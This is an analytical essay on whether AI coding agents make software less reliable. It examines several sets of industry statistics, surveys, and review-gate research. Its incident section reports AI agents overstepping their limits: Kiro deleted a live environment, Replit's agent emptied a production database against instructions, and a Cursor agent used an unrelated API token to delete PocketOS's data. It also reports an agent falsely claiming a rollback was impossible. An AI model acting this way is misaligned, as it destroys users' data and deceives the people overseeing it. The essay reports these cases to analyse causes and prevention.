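The three increases can't all be totals for the same teams. If incidents rose by 57.9% and the ratio of incidents to merged pull requests rose by 242.7%, the number of merged pull requests must have fallen by 54%. If merged pull requests did rise by 16.2%, monthly incidents must have almost quadrupled to produce that ratio. The 16.2% is per developer, so a shrinking workforce could in principle explain the mismatch, but the teams would have to have lost about 60% of their developers.

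One possible explanation is that the incident and pull request figures come from different teams. Faros published a measure if at least six companies had data for it, so the companies that record incidents may not be the ones that supplied the pull request figures.

Averaging could also produce the mismatch. Suppose team A has ten incidents a month throughout, but the number of pull requests it merges each month falls from 100 to 20, perhaps because it has started planning a new product. Its incidents per pull request rise by 400%. Team B goes from 100 pull requests and ten incidents a month to 200 pull requests and 20 incidents, so its ratio stays the same. The average of the two changes is a 200% rise, but the teams' combined ratio rises by only 36%, from 20 incidents in 200 pull requests to 30 in 220. Faros calculated a percentage change for each team but does not explain in its description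 of the method how it combined them.

The same problem may affect code churn, the number of lines deleted for each line added, which Faros reports rose 861%. With that increase, a team that used to delete 10 lines for every 100 it added would now delete 96, so its program would have almost stopped growing, and one that used to delete 20 would now delete 192, so its program would be shrinking fast. Few teams can have changed that much. Faros acknowledges that the deletions could be wasted AI code or a useful clear-out of old systems.

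Faros has also described the incident ratio inconsistently. In a heading in the *Frequently Asked Questions*, it states that the probability of an incident per merged change has more than tripled. In the text below, it corrects this to "a ratio, not a probability", because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and some incidents are unrelated to the latest merge.

The bug figures are much more consistent with each other. An increase of 28.7% in bugs per pull request and 16.2% in pull requests per developer would give about 50% more bugs per developer, close to the reported 54%. The rise in bugs, or the 57.9% rise in monthly incidents, is a better single number to take from Faros than the 242.7%.

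Faros calls the trend in bugs an acceleration because its 2025 report found a rise of only 9% per developer. Elsewhere in the newer report, it warns that the two datasets cover different samples and can't establish a precise trend, so the comparison is weak evidence of acceleration. Faros has since published another report, *The Speed Trap*, according to its website.

### What to divide by

Even with consistent data, AI can look harmful or helpful depending on the denominator. Faros found that pull requests grew by about half in size. It says it has not yet checked whether bugs and incidents still rise after adjusting for size, but its published averages allow a rough estimate.

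| Way of counting | Bugs | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Total, for a team that stays the same size | +54% | +58% |
| Per pull request | +29% | +36% |
| Per line changed | −15% | −10% |

The 36% and the bottom row are calculations from Faros's averages, which may come from different teams, so these figures could be far off. Still, a critic could report that bugs have risen by half, and a supporter could report from the same data that AI has made each line of code safer.

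Lines are a poor unit for counting bugs, however. If an agent takes 200 lines to write a feature that a person would write in 100, and both versions contain one bug, the agent's code has half as many bugs per line, but users are no better off. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines needed bug fixes more often than people's lines, which is stronger evidence because they tracked what happened to each line.

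Commit counts have become even less reliable. GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Smith, 2026, *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*). If the number of failures had stayed the same, failures per commit would have fallen by more than 80%. An agent can save its work after every small step, so a company could lower its failures per commit just by letting agents commit more often.

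The change failure rate has a similar weakness, because a team can lower it by splitting a risky release into one risky release and nine harmless ones. The number of merged changes can also vary widely. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how the increase in code changes led Spotify to review its quality and reliability controls.

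### Recovery in CircleCI's builds

More recent data are more encouraging. CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software companies, recorded more than 22 million workflows, or sequences of these checks, in August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, reported that the success rate had recovered from a five-year low on main branches, the shared versions of programs into which developers merge their changes. Teams were also repairing broken main branches sooner and running more checks in each workflow.

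The recovery in build success is evidence against the view that AI can only make code worse over time. It fits DORA's forecast of a dip and then a recovery, though one recovery among one company's customers is a weak test of that forecast. It doesn't contradict Faros, whose analysis ended in March and covered incidents in production. A successful build can still contain errors that the tests missed. If teams had weakened their tests, the success rate would have risen while users met more faults, but the increase in checks makes that explanation less likely.

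Teams may also have become choosier about what they merge. The number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had risen by 40% since the first quarter of 2026, compared with 17% on main branches. The ratio of main-branch to feature-branch workflows had fallen by about 16%. Some of the work that had not reached main may have been bad code that reviewers or tests stopped, in which case the checks were working, and some may have been waiting to be merged.

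Confident Commit suspects that teams are starting more work than they can finish, and explains the cost with Little's law, a result from operations research:

average time to finish a change = changes in progress ÷ changes finished per week.

A team that has 20 changes in progress and finishes 10 a week takes two weeks to finish each one. If agents let the team work on 40 at once and it still finishes 10 a week, each change takes four weeks. The delay limits the harm a careless engineer can do, at least for a time, because unfinished changes can't cause outages, but it also holds up everyone else's work.

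The gains in output were very uneven. The busiest 5% of main-branch workflows ran 10.4 times as often as the median one, up from 9.1 times in the previous quarter. daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* summarises an earlier CircleCI analysis, which found that average throughput had risen by 59% in a year, with the gains concentrated in the top 5% of teams. A typical team may therefore have had much less extra code to check than the averages suggest.

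### What engineering leaders believe

In July and August 2026, the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. The survey establishes only that most of these leaders believe AI code causes outages, although the headline states it as fact.

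The respondents may well be right about particular incidents. But even if they all were, the 81% would be little evidence about risk, because a large company has many incidents. Suppose a company has ten in six months, and AI wrote 15% of the changes behind them, the same as its share of all the company's changes. AI code is then no riskier than other code, but the chance that at least one of the ten incidents involves AI is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. To learn whether AI raises the risk, the pollsters would have had to ask how many incidents had no link to AI and how much of the code AI had written.

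InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey commissioned by Undo, which sells debugging tools. The leaders surveyed all worked on critical software with complicated code, where one would expect more trouble than elsewhere. They estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code, and that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before anyone fully understood it. It is hard to see how a senior manager could know the 35% figure with any accuracy. Of those surveyed, 79% said that their release cycles were no faster than before AI.

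JetBrains, another company that sells programming tools, also asked about AI in its 2026 survey on automated builds and releases. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* that teams using AI said the number of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to judge. This is a reason for caution about every survey in this field, because if teams find it hard to judge their software's reliability, their answers about whether AI has reduced it can't be very accurate.

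### Whose changes fail

None of these sources separates error-prone contributors from their colleagues. DORA comes closest because it measured each respondent's AI adoption, but it asked about failures across the whole application or service that the respondent worked on. A careful engineer who uses AI heavily and shares a service with a reckless colleague would therefore report high adoption and high instability.

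DORA's question about trust might have been more revealing, because someone who trusts AI output completely is more likely to submit it unread, which is what worries Zechner. But DORA combined trust with reliance and habitual use because people answered the three questions in similar ways, so the published results can't show whether trust in particular goes with more failures.

Faros's "bugs per developer" is an average, so it also doesn't identify who wrote the bugs. Suppose ten engineers each used to produce one bug a month, and the team's monthly total then rises by 54%, from 10 to 15.4. All ten may have got somewhat worse, which would mean the company has a problem with its tools or its reviews. Or nine may have stayed the same while the tenth now produces 6.4 bugs a month, in which case the company has a problem with one engineer who has been given an agent.

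Faros could probably tell the two apart, because its data come from code repositories, incident systems and personnel records. For at least some bugs, it should be possible to trace the faulty change to its author and compare that person's record before and after they began using AI. The results could be misleading, because the person who submitted a change may not have made the bad decision, and engineers who expect to be ranked by their bugs will have a reason to stop reporting them.

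## Reports of outages and deleted data

Unlike pooled figures such as those from Faros, accounts of single incidents can sometimes trace a failure to the decision behind it, because they describe who or what ran a command, with which permissions, and how long the repair took. The best-known accounts involving AI concern Amazon, the business community SaaStr, and PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms.

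Most of these accounts come from people or companies with a stake in how the incidents are explained. Amazon sells the coding agent in the first case. The founder of PocketOS had customers in trouble and had contacted lawyers, and the hosting company he blames needs to keep its own customers. Their accounts are most believable where they agree or where one admits something embarrassing.

### Kiro and Cost Explorer

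In mid-December 2025, an outage in mainland China affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, what they are spending. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to change the system, and that the agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without human intervention, and called the result "small but entirely foreseeable".

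Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, identifies the rebuild as a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, an AWS tool that builds a set of cloud resources from a written template. Rebuilding a test environment this way can be quicker than finding the fault, but rebuilding the environment that serves customers takes the service down until the new one works.

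In February 2026 Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. The misconfigured control was a role, which on AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a task. Amazon added that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Quinn objects to that description because AWS runs its Chinese regions as a separate "partition", and Cost Explorer was down for the whole partition.

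For the most part, Amazon explains why the deletion was possible, and the newspaper's sources explain why it happened. Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment.

Amazon and the newspaper also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. So the newspaper seems to have been right that there was a second incident but wrong about which part of the company it affected.

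An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment just as fast, since it takes a command or two, but would have been less likely to want to. Somebody who knew that customers were using the system would probably have tried a smaller repair first or asked a colleague. However, we can't tell whether the engineers had asked Kiro for something drastic without seeing their instructions. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, which suggests that one person's approval had been enough before.

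### Amazon's shop in March 2026

Amazon's online shop had far larger failures three months later, and AI's part in them is harder to establish. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times count of four high-severity incidents in one week. The causes and losses are public for two of them, from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* covers the first, and NDTV relays the details of both.

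| | 2 March | 5 March |
|---|---|---|
| What customers saw | Wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts | No checkout, account details or prices for nearly six hours |
| Reported cause | Amazon's AI assistant Q was "one of the primary contributors" | A change that went live without the formal documentation and approval process |
| Reported losses | Nearly 120,000 orders and 1.6 million website errors | 6.3 million orders |

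About 98% of the 6.4 million orders lost in the outages of 2 and 5 March were lost on 5 March, in a failure with no reported link to AI, so attributing the combined total to AI greatly overstates its role. The total is also an estimate, since some of those customers presumably came back and bought the same things later. Public complaints are an even poorer guide to the scale. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, mentions a little over 22,000 user reports on the outage tracker Downdetector, or about one for every 290 orders lost on 5 March.

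Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not date the incident, but it is presumably the one on 2 March, for which the internal review named Q.

Amazon also says the cause of this incident was "unrelated to AI", which is hard to accept when its own next paragraphs describe an AI tool giving the bad advice. Amazon seems to reason that engineers get bad advice from many places, and that the real fault lay in systems that "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact" than it should have had. That is a fair point about the size of the failure, but it doesn't explain why the engineer made the error. An internal review that lists Q among the main contributors explains that better.

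This is the AI-linked case that a person could most easily have caused without AI. The engineer could have opened the old wiki page and followed it, with the same result in about the same time. But the AI tool may have removed a clue that the advice was old, because a wiki page usually shows the date of its last edit and an answer based on the page may not. Amazon hasn't said whether the engineer could see where the advice came from.

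The failure on 5 March occurred because someone put a change into production without going through the approval process. This could have happened without AI, since people in a hurry skipped approvals long before coding agents existed.

### The briefing note

The claim that AI had a wider role comes from a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March, which the Financial Times saw and reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their features. It listed new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards among the contributing factors. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, asked staff to attend the weekly meeting, which is normally optional.

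According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of the note, and somebody had deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. That person may have deleted it because it was wrong or embarrassing.

Amazon's denial and the original note can both be true because they cover different periods. Amazon was describing a few outages in one week in March, and said only one involved AI, while Treadwell was describing a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025. Both accounts would be right if AI-assisted changes had contributed to several failures between September and February. The newspaper says the note didn't list the incidents the group planned to discuss, so outsiders can't check how many of the earlier ones involved AI.

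Most of the weaknesses that Treadwell listed are not specific to AI. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, which gives more of the document, reports that some updates spread too widely because "control planes", the systems that send settings and updates to many other systems, lacked suitable safeguards. In other cases, data corruption took hours to undo. Some failures happened because no rule required two people to authorise a change, or because people bypassed the rule.

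Over the same period, Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that because of the cuts, their units now faced more "Sev2" incidents, which need a rapid response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the increase in outages. Because the company was adopting AI and shrinking its workforce at the same time, the rise in failures doesn't by itself show which was responsible. Each may also have made the other's effects worse, if fewer people had to review more changes.

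### The 90-day reset

Treadwell responded with temporary rules, which Business Insider called a 90-day "code safety reset". They covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, whose failure can directly affect customers. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two people to review a change before making it, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that enforced Amazon's central reliability rules. Treadwell described this as "controlled friction". He also promised longer-lasting safeguards, some "agentic" (using AI agents) and others "deterministic" (using fixed rules that give the same answer every time).

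According to the Financial Times, Treadwell's note also said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and it told Fortune specifically that juniors did not need senior sign-off. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, reported the rule as fact six days after Amazon's denial.

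The reset applied to changes to critical systems, regardless of who made them or whether they used AI, so Amazon could run it and still truthfully deny having rules for AI users. Treadwell may have planned the sign-off rule and then dropped it, or the note may have described a local practice. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* paraphrases Amazon as denying that juniors need sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change. That would leave room for a narrower rule, but the wording is the outlet's.

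The disagreement matters because the two rules address different risks. The sign-off rule would treat inexperienced engineers using AI tools as a special risk, much as critics of coding agents do. The reset covers systems that can stop millions of orders, regardless of who changes them. Only the reset would clearly have covered the change on 5 March, because no account of that change gives the author's grade or mentions AI.

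If the 335 systems failed less often during the reset, that would be weak evidence that the rules worked, because Amazon introduced them after an exceptionally bad week and better weeks would probably have followed anyway. A difference-in-differences comparison with Amazon's less critical systems would be a fairer test. It would also need to include any harm the rules caused, such as delays to urgent repairs that had to wait for a second reviewer.

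Later in the year, Terkowitz (2026) admitted in a memo to Amazon staff, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, that some teams had measured people by how much they used AI tools or how many code changes they made. Terkowitz called such measures "deeply flawed" and recommended judging engineers by long-term results, but added that the measures had so far correlated well with the results that matter. Terkowitz also urged every engineer to bring AI into daily work as soon as possible. In the harm formula, rewarding the number of changes gives engineers a reason to raise N, which a careless engineer can do more easily than a careful one.

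### The Replit agent and SaaStr's database

Amazon's engineers were professionals in a large organisation with many controls, but Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was working largely alone when he lost a database in July 2025. He was building an application by describing what he wanted to the agent of Replit, a company that hosts software and helps people write it. He posted about the experiment on X as he went.

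Lemkin wrote that he had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. It still ran a command that emptied the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. Before this change, an agent experimenting with the program could reach the live data. Masad also promised a mode for planning with the agent in which it could not change the code.

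A programmer with access to that database could have emptied it in seconds, but Lemkin was not a professional programmer and would probably have had no application to damage without an agent. The agent had both effects that people in this debate attribute to it. It let someone with little engineering experience produce working software, and it let him lose live data before he had learned how to protect it, for example by keeping a separate copy for experiments. The false claim about the rollback could have done as much harm as the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that could still be recovered.

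### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS believed that its test environment was separate from production. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's production data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

PocketOS was using the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, for a routine task in its test environment. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It needed an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web addresses, but Railway accepted it for any operation, including deleting production data. The agent deleted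 the volume in nine seconds with a single request, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses, which were his customers, reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. When he published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

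*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's reply, reports that the company recovered all the deleted data. Railway keeps extra backups at another site in case of disasters, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane agrees the data is back. His customers still lost a working weekend, but anyone who relied on his original post would wrongly count this as permanent data loss.

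Crane and Abdelwahab partly disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, but the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and the easiest path gave too much access. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway handled deletions in a seriously inconsistent way. Someone who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but a deletion sent through the API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

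Crane relies heavily on what he calls the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had broken its instructions. This may well be accurate, and it fits the sequence of commands. But a language model writes such an explanation afterwards, in response to an accusing question, and can produce a plausible one whether or not it reflects why the model acted as it did. The record of the request to Railway is much better evidence than this explanation.

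A person with that token could have sent the same request and done the same damage in nine seconds. But an engineer with a login problem in a test environment would seldom search unrelated files for someone else's credentials. An engineer who wanted to delete a volume would also probably have used the dashboard, which would have left two days to undo the deletion. The token had caused no trouble until a program found it in a file, recognised it and used it.

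### What people and ordinary automation have done

A single command can cause a major outage without an AI agent being involved. On 28 February 2017, an AWS engineer investigating a slow billing system ran a command from an approved set of instructions to take a few servers out of service. Lee (2026) recounts in *5 lessons from Amazon's S3 cloud blunder* that the engineer entered one value wrongly and removed far more servers than intended. These included servers that track where every file in that region is stored in S3, Amazon's main storage service. The failure lasted about three to three and a half hours, depending on who measured it, and took down parts of many other services and websites. Amazon could not update its status page for a while because the page's icons were stored on S3.

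That outage did far more harm than the loss of Cost Explorer in China. Amazon promised a remedy similar to the later ones, a change to a tool that had let someone remove too much capacity too quickly.

Conventional software can also act before anyone can intervene. In October 2025, an automated system at AWS erased the regional network address of DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, and the disruption spread to other services. Hall (2026) notes in *AI code quality* that the published cause was a race condition, not AI-written code. A race condition is a fault that appears only when two processes happen to run in an unlucky order. In November 2026, a router in Arkansas stopped American flights, another case of a small action with wide effects.

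Coding agents therefore differ from people in ways other than the speed of one destructive act. Abdelwahab says that agents take more actions, that what they do is less closely tied to what somebody asked for, and that they tend to carry on after a mistake, when a person would stop and get help. This is a hosting company's view of its customers' agents, given without figures, and people also sometimes carry on when they should stop. Still, the number of actions alone could matter a great deal.

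Suppose a login can delete production data, and one in every 10,000 actions taken with it does so by mistake. An engineer who takes ten actions a week with this login will cause an accident about once every 19 years on average. An agent that takes 500 a week with the same error rate will cause one about every 20 weeks. Giving the login that much power was the same bad decision in both cases, but with only the engineer using it, the company could have gone many years without an accident.

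### Who is to blame

Orosz holds engineers responsible for the damage when they let an agent run without guardrails, just as he would blame himself and not his text editor if he deleted two lines of code and a server crashed. But he partly excuses them because agents go wrong in ways that people don't expect until they have seen it happen, and because companies such as Amazon push their staff to use agents as much as possible.

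The comparison with a text editor is weak in one respect. An editor deletes the lines its user selects, whereas Kiro, according to the newspaper's sources, chose what to delete. The engineer is responsible for giving Kiro broad access, but a complete explanation also has to cover what Kiro did with it.

Quinn attacks Amazon for laying off thousands of people, pressing the remaining engineers to use AI, and then blaming them for supervising it badly when something breaks. He contrasts this with AWS's usual candour about its failures. He argues that a company that credits AI with its gains should also acknowledge AI's part in its losses. He doesn't claim that the tools are especially dangerous or that Amazon's outages were unusual in number or severity.

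In the PocketOS case, Crane blames Cursor for advertising protections that didn't work, and Railway for its tokens, its instant deletions and the location of its backups. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* faults PocketOS for using an agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. By Crane's account, that criticism is unfair, because the task was in a test environment and he didn't know what the token could do. Still, the agent could read a PocketOS file that contained a working credential, and PocketOS could have prevented that without Railway's help.

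Part of this disagreement comes from assuming that each accident had a single cause. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role, but the wide role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a different plan. Likewise, the PocketOS accident required both the token and the agent's decision to use it. Identifying one cause therefore does not rule out the other.

For prevention, permissions deserve more attention than the agent's judgement. Amazon required peer review for access to production, Replit separated its databases, and Railway delayed deletions. All of these measures would limit a careless person as well as an agent. However, the companies' choice of remedies is biased evidence, because companies fix what they control. Railway could change its own API by the end of the week but could not change the judgement of Anthropic's model.

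The blame and the remedies are weak evidence about error-prone engineers, and none of the accounts describes the track record of the people at Amazon or PocketOS. Orosz suggests that inexperienced engineers may have trusted AI too much in Amazon's outages, but that is a guess based on the disputed sign-off rule. In three of the four AI-linked cases, the agent chose the destructive step and people's role was to give it access. These cases are evidence that an agent can be an error-prone contributor. Only the case of the engineer who followed the old wiki's advice fits the idea of AI helping a person carry out a bad decision.

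### How often it happens, and what AI prevented

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen. After the PocketOS case, organisations can't safely assume that an agent will leave another task's credential alone. But no number of cases is enough to estimate the failure rate without a count of how many times agents worked on live systems without incident.

Publicity makes the selection bias worse. A 13-hour outage of a cost report in one country, with no customer inquiries, would normally have got only a brief notice on a status page. It became international news because Kiro was involved. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. When a company loses a database because an employee typed the wrong name, the incident is less newsworthy and the company has less reason to publicise it.

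There are also pressures to understate AI's role. Amazon has publicly played it down, and somebody removed the mention of AI from the company's briefing note. An engineer who pasted a chatbot's command into a production system may prefer to call the resulting failure his own mistake. So the published cases could overstate or understate AI's share of failures, and it is impossible to tell which from the cases alone.

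Incident reports leave out the failures that AI prevented. If an agent flags a faulty deletion while an engineer is writing it, there is no outage and nobody writes a report. Suppose agents at one company cause four outages in a year and catch ten faults that would each have caused one. The company has six fewer outages than it would have had without agents, but its incident records include the four outages they caused and none of the ten they prevented. No number of incident reports could refute Goedecke's argument that agents stop weak engineers' worst mistakes, because the argument is about these unrecorded cases.

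Amazon reviews its failures, including ones too small for customers to notice, through an internal process called Correction of Error. If it recorded for every failure whether AI had written the change, given the advice or run the command, and recorded the same for a random sample of changes that caused no trouble, it could calculate whether AI-assisted changes fail more often than others. To account for failures that agents prevented, it would also have to compare similar teams with and without agents over the same months.

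## Whether review gates reduce the harm

After its bad week in March 2026, Amazon required a second reviewer for changes to its most important systems, and many companies would do the same. Using review to guard against careless engineers with fast agents assumes that it stopped a good share of bad changes before agents arrived. Research from years earlier found that its effectiveness depends a great deal on who does the reviewing.

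### Approval by people outside the team

The best-known finding comes from *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018), a book based on surveys of people who work in software. Organisations that required approval from an outside manager or committee (a change advisory board) before a change reached production delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. Their change failure rate was no lower. *Accelerate* concluded that such approval was worse than having no approval process.

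In *Book review*, Warne (2019) describes the better-performing teams as those with either peer review alone or no approval process. The finding therefore favours both over outside approval, but doesn't show that peer review is better than no approval process. *Chapter 7*, a reader's notes on the book Warne reviews, reports that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance.

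A later survey report, DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), tested the idea again. Respondents whose organisations had a formal outside approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and DORA again found no evidence that fewer of their releases failed. It did find support for an explanation, which is that extra approvals slow a team down, so it saves up its changes and releases them in larger and riskier batches. (One sentence in the report describes heavy approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean that it worked. This is probably a slip, because the next paragraph describes the earlier research as finding no benefit.)

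Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports separate research that similarly found no correlation between sending every change to a board and either the change failure rate or availability. However, effective change management in general was strongly correlated with better availability, so the problem may be treating every change alike.

These findings are all correlations, and they could hide a real benefit. Suppose companies with fragile systems are the ones that set up approval boards, and the boards bring their failure rate down to the average. A survey would then find no difference between companies with and without boards. DORA says that organisations often add approvals in response to failures.

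A review board can also reduce harm without lowering the failure rate, by reducing the number of releases. If it slows a team from 100 releases a month to 50, and 5% fail either way, failures drop from five a month to 2.5, even if the board never spots an error. Zechner wants a similar effect from his daily limit on agents' output. But this works only if the team makes fewer changes. If the same changes go out in half as many releases, each release is twice as large and, by DORA's explanation, a larger share of them should fail.

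Review boards seem to reject very few changes. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Its report, *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that at some firms the board rejected nothing all year. Major changes led to incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes, probably because they are more complicated rather than because they received extra scrutiny. A board that rejects nothing can still help if engineers prepare more carefully because they know it will review their work. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for over a year had fewer incidents per change, which is some evidence in favour of formal process, although stable companies may also be better at many other things.

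When the problem is a bad decision rather than a slip, people outside the team may know what the team doesn't, as the refunds department does at the online shop. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that boards stop approving individual changes and focus on notifying and coordinating teams. A notice that baskets will disappear after 30 days might well reach a refunds clerk who would never see a pull request.

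### What colleagues catch

The evidence on peer review is mixed. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues for abolishing the practice, cites a study by Bacchelli and Bird at Microsoft. They found that catching defects was a main reason for review, but most comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about the purpose of a change. Another Microsoft study concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. A longer version of Monperrus's paper adds a study by McIntosh and colleagues, who found that software tended to have fewer defects after release when people had reviewed more of its code. Monperrus points out that disciplined teams may simply review more and also write better code. The weak link Xia and Miller found between unreviewed merges and later work on agents' code has the same problem.

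Comments are an imperfect measure of what review achieves. An engineer who expects a colleague to read her change may check it more carefully first, which the comments don't show. Questions about a change's purpose can also help catch bad decisions. Asking the shop's engineer why the old baskets have to be removed is about the best chance a reviewer, or anyone else, has of discovering the refunds problem before release.

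Large changes leave less time for such questions. A reviewer with an hour has 18 seconds per line for a 200-line change, but less than one second per line for a 5,000-line change. In their 2026 talk *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, Ronacher and his colleague Cristina Poncela Cubeiro use a 5,000-line pull request as an example. They observe that such a change needs the most careful judgement and is also the most tempting to approve without careful review.

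*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average number of lines in each change merged by a person at Meta rose by 106% in a year, while each developer submitted 51% more changes on average. If both averages describe the same developers, each now produces about three times as many lines as before. With the same number of reviewers working the same hours, each line would get about a third of the attention. Adams and colleagues attribute over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to agents, and report that a falling share of changes is reviewed within 24 hours.

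Splitting a large change into smaller pull requests helps less than expected. In *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, Boonstra (2026) describes trying this at Google Cloud with an enormous pull request that included a rewritten dashboard. The first piece could not merge without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. Colleagues were editing the same files, and by the end of the week the team's main branch was broken and nobody could test the parts together. This is one engineer's story, but it shows that small pull requests save reviewers' time only if each one makes sense on its own.

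### Ronacher, Monperrus and OpenAI on gates

Ronacher wants to keep people in charge of what a program becomes, and accepts that this means slower work. He argues that if code arrives faster than people can deal with it, the only way to keep a project working is to reject some of it. Pi, the framework Zechner created, automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. That gate applies to contributors instead of changes, making it one of the few measures aimed directly at the error-prone contributor. It would be harder to use in a company, where the untrusted person is an employee with work to do.

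His deeper reason is that a machine can't be held responsible for a failure, so somebody who can be must understand what it wrote. He doesn't think that person must check everything, though. When an automated review finds plain bugs or breaches of a project's written rules, Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro send them back to the agent. They refer changes to permissions, new outside components and database migrations (changes to the structure of a live database) to a person, because the right answer depends on facts outside the code. For example, the danger of a migration depends on how much data the production database holds. Their tool flags these changes but doesn't block them, so its benefit still depends on somebody considering them carefully.

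Monperrus would end compulsory human review for most changes. He argues that agents can find defects, enforce a project's style, explain changes to colleagues and keep a team informed, all more cheaply than people, who at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. An agent can also read the whole program and its history, whereas people usually read only the changed lines. He considers having agents write code and people approve it a dead end. Agents' mistakes are hard to see in code that looks right, so tired reviewers approve it because the tests passed, and the organisation wrongly believes it has a safeguard.

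That second argument is stronger, and it fits with the decline in human review at the firm He and colleagues studied. The claim that agents are adequate replacements for human reviewers has less support, because Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on benchmarks in which agents repair known faults. An agent that can fix a bug once someone reports it may still miss that bug when reviewing a change.

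He also makes exceptions for high-risk changes, new designs, regulated code and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The last exception covers the shop's deletion, since nobody told the agent about refunds. But the engineer didn't know about refunds either, so she would have had no reason to ask for a human review. An exception for unknown requirements is very hard to apply unless something else about the change, such as deleting customers' records, prompts a human review.

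OpenAI's 2026 account of building software with its agent Codex takes a different line again. Its engineers kept few gates that could block a merge, on the grounds that correcting a mistake is cheap and waiting is expensive. This is a claim about costs, and it can be written as a condition. A gate is worth having if

p × c × R > W.

Here p is the chance that a change is wrong, c is the chance that this gate catches an error that nothing else would, R is the harm the error would do before anyone fixed it, and W is the loss from reviewing and waiting.

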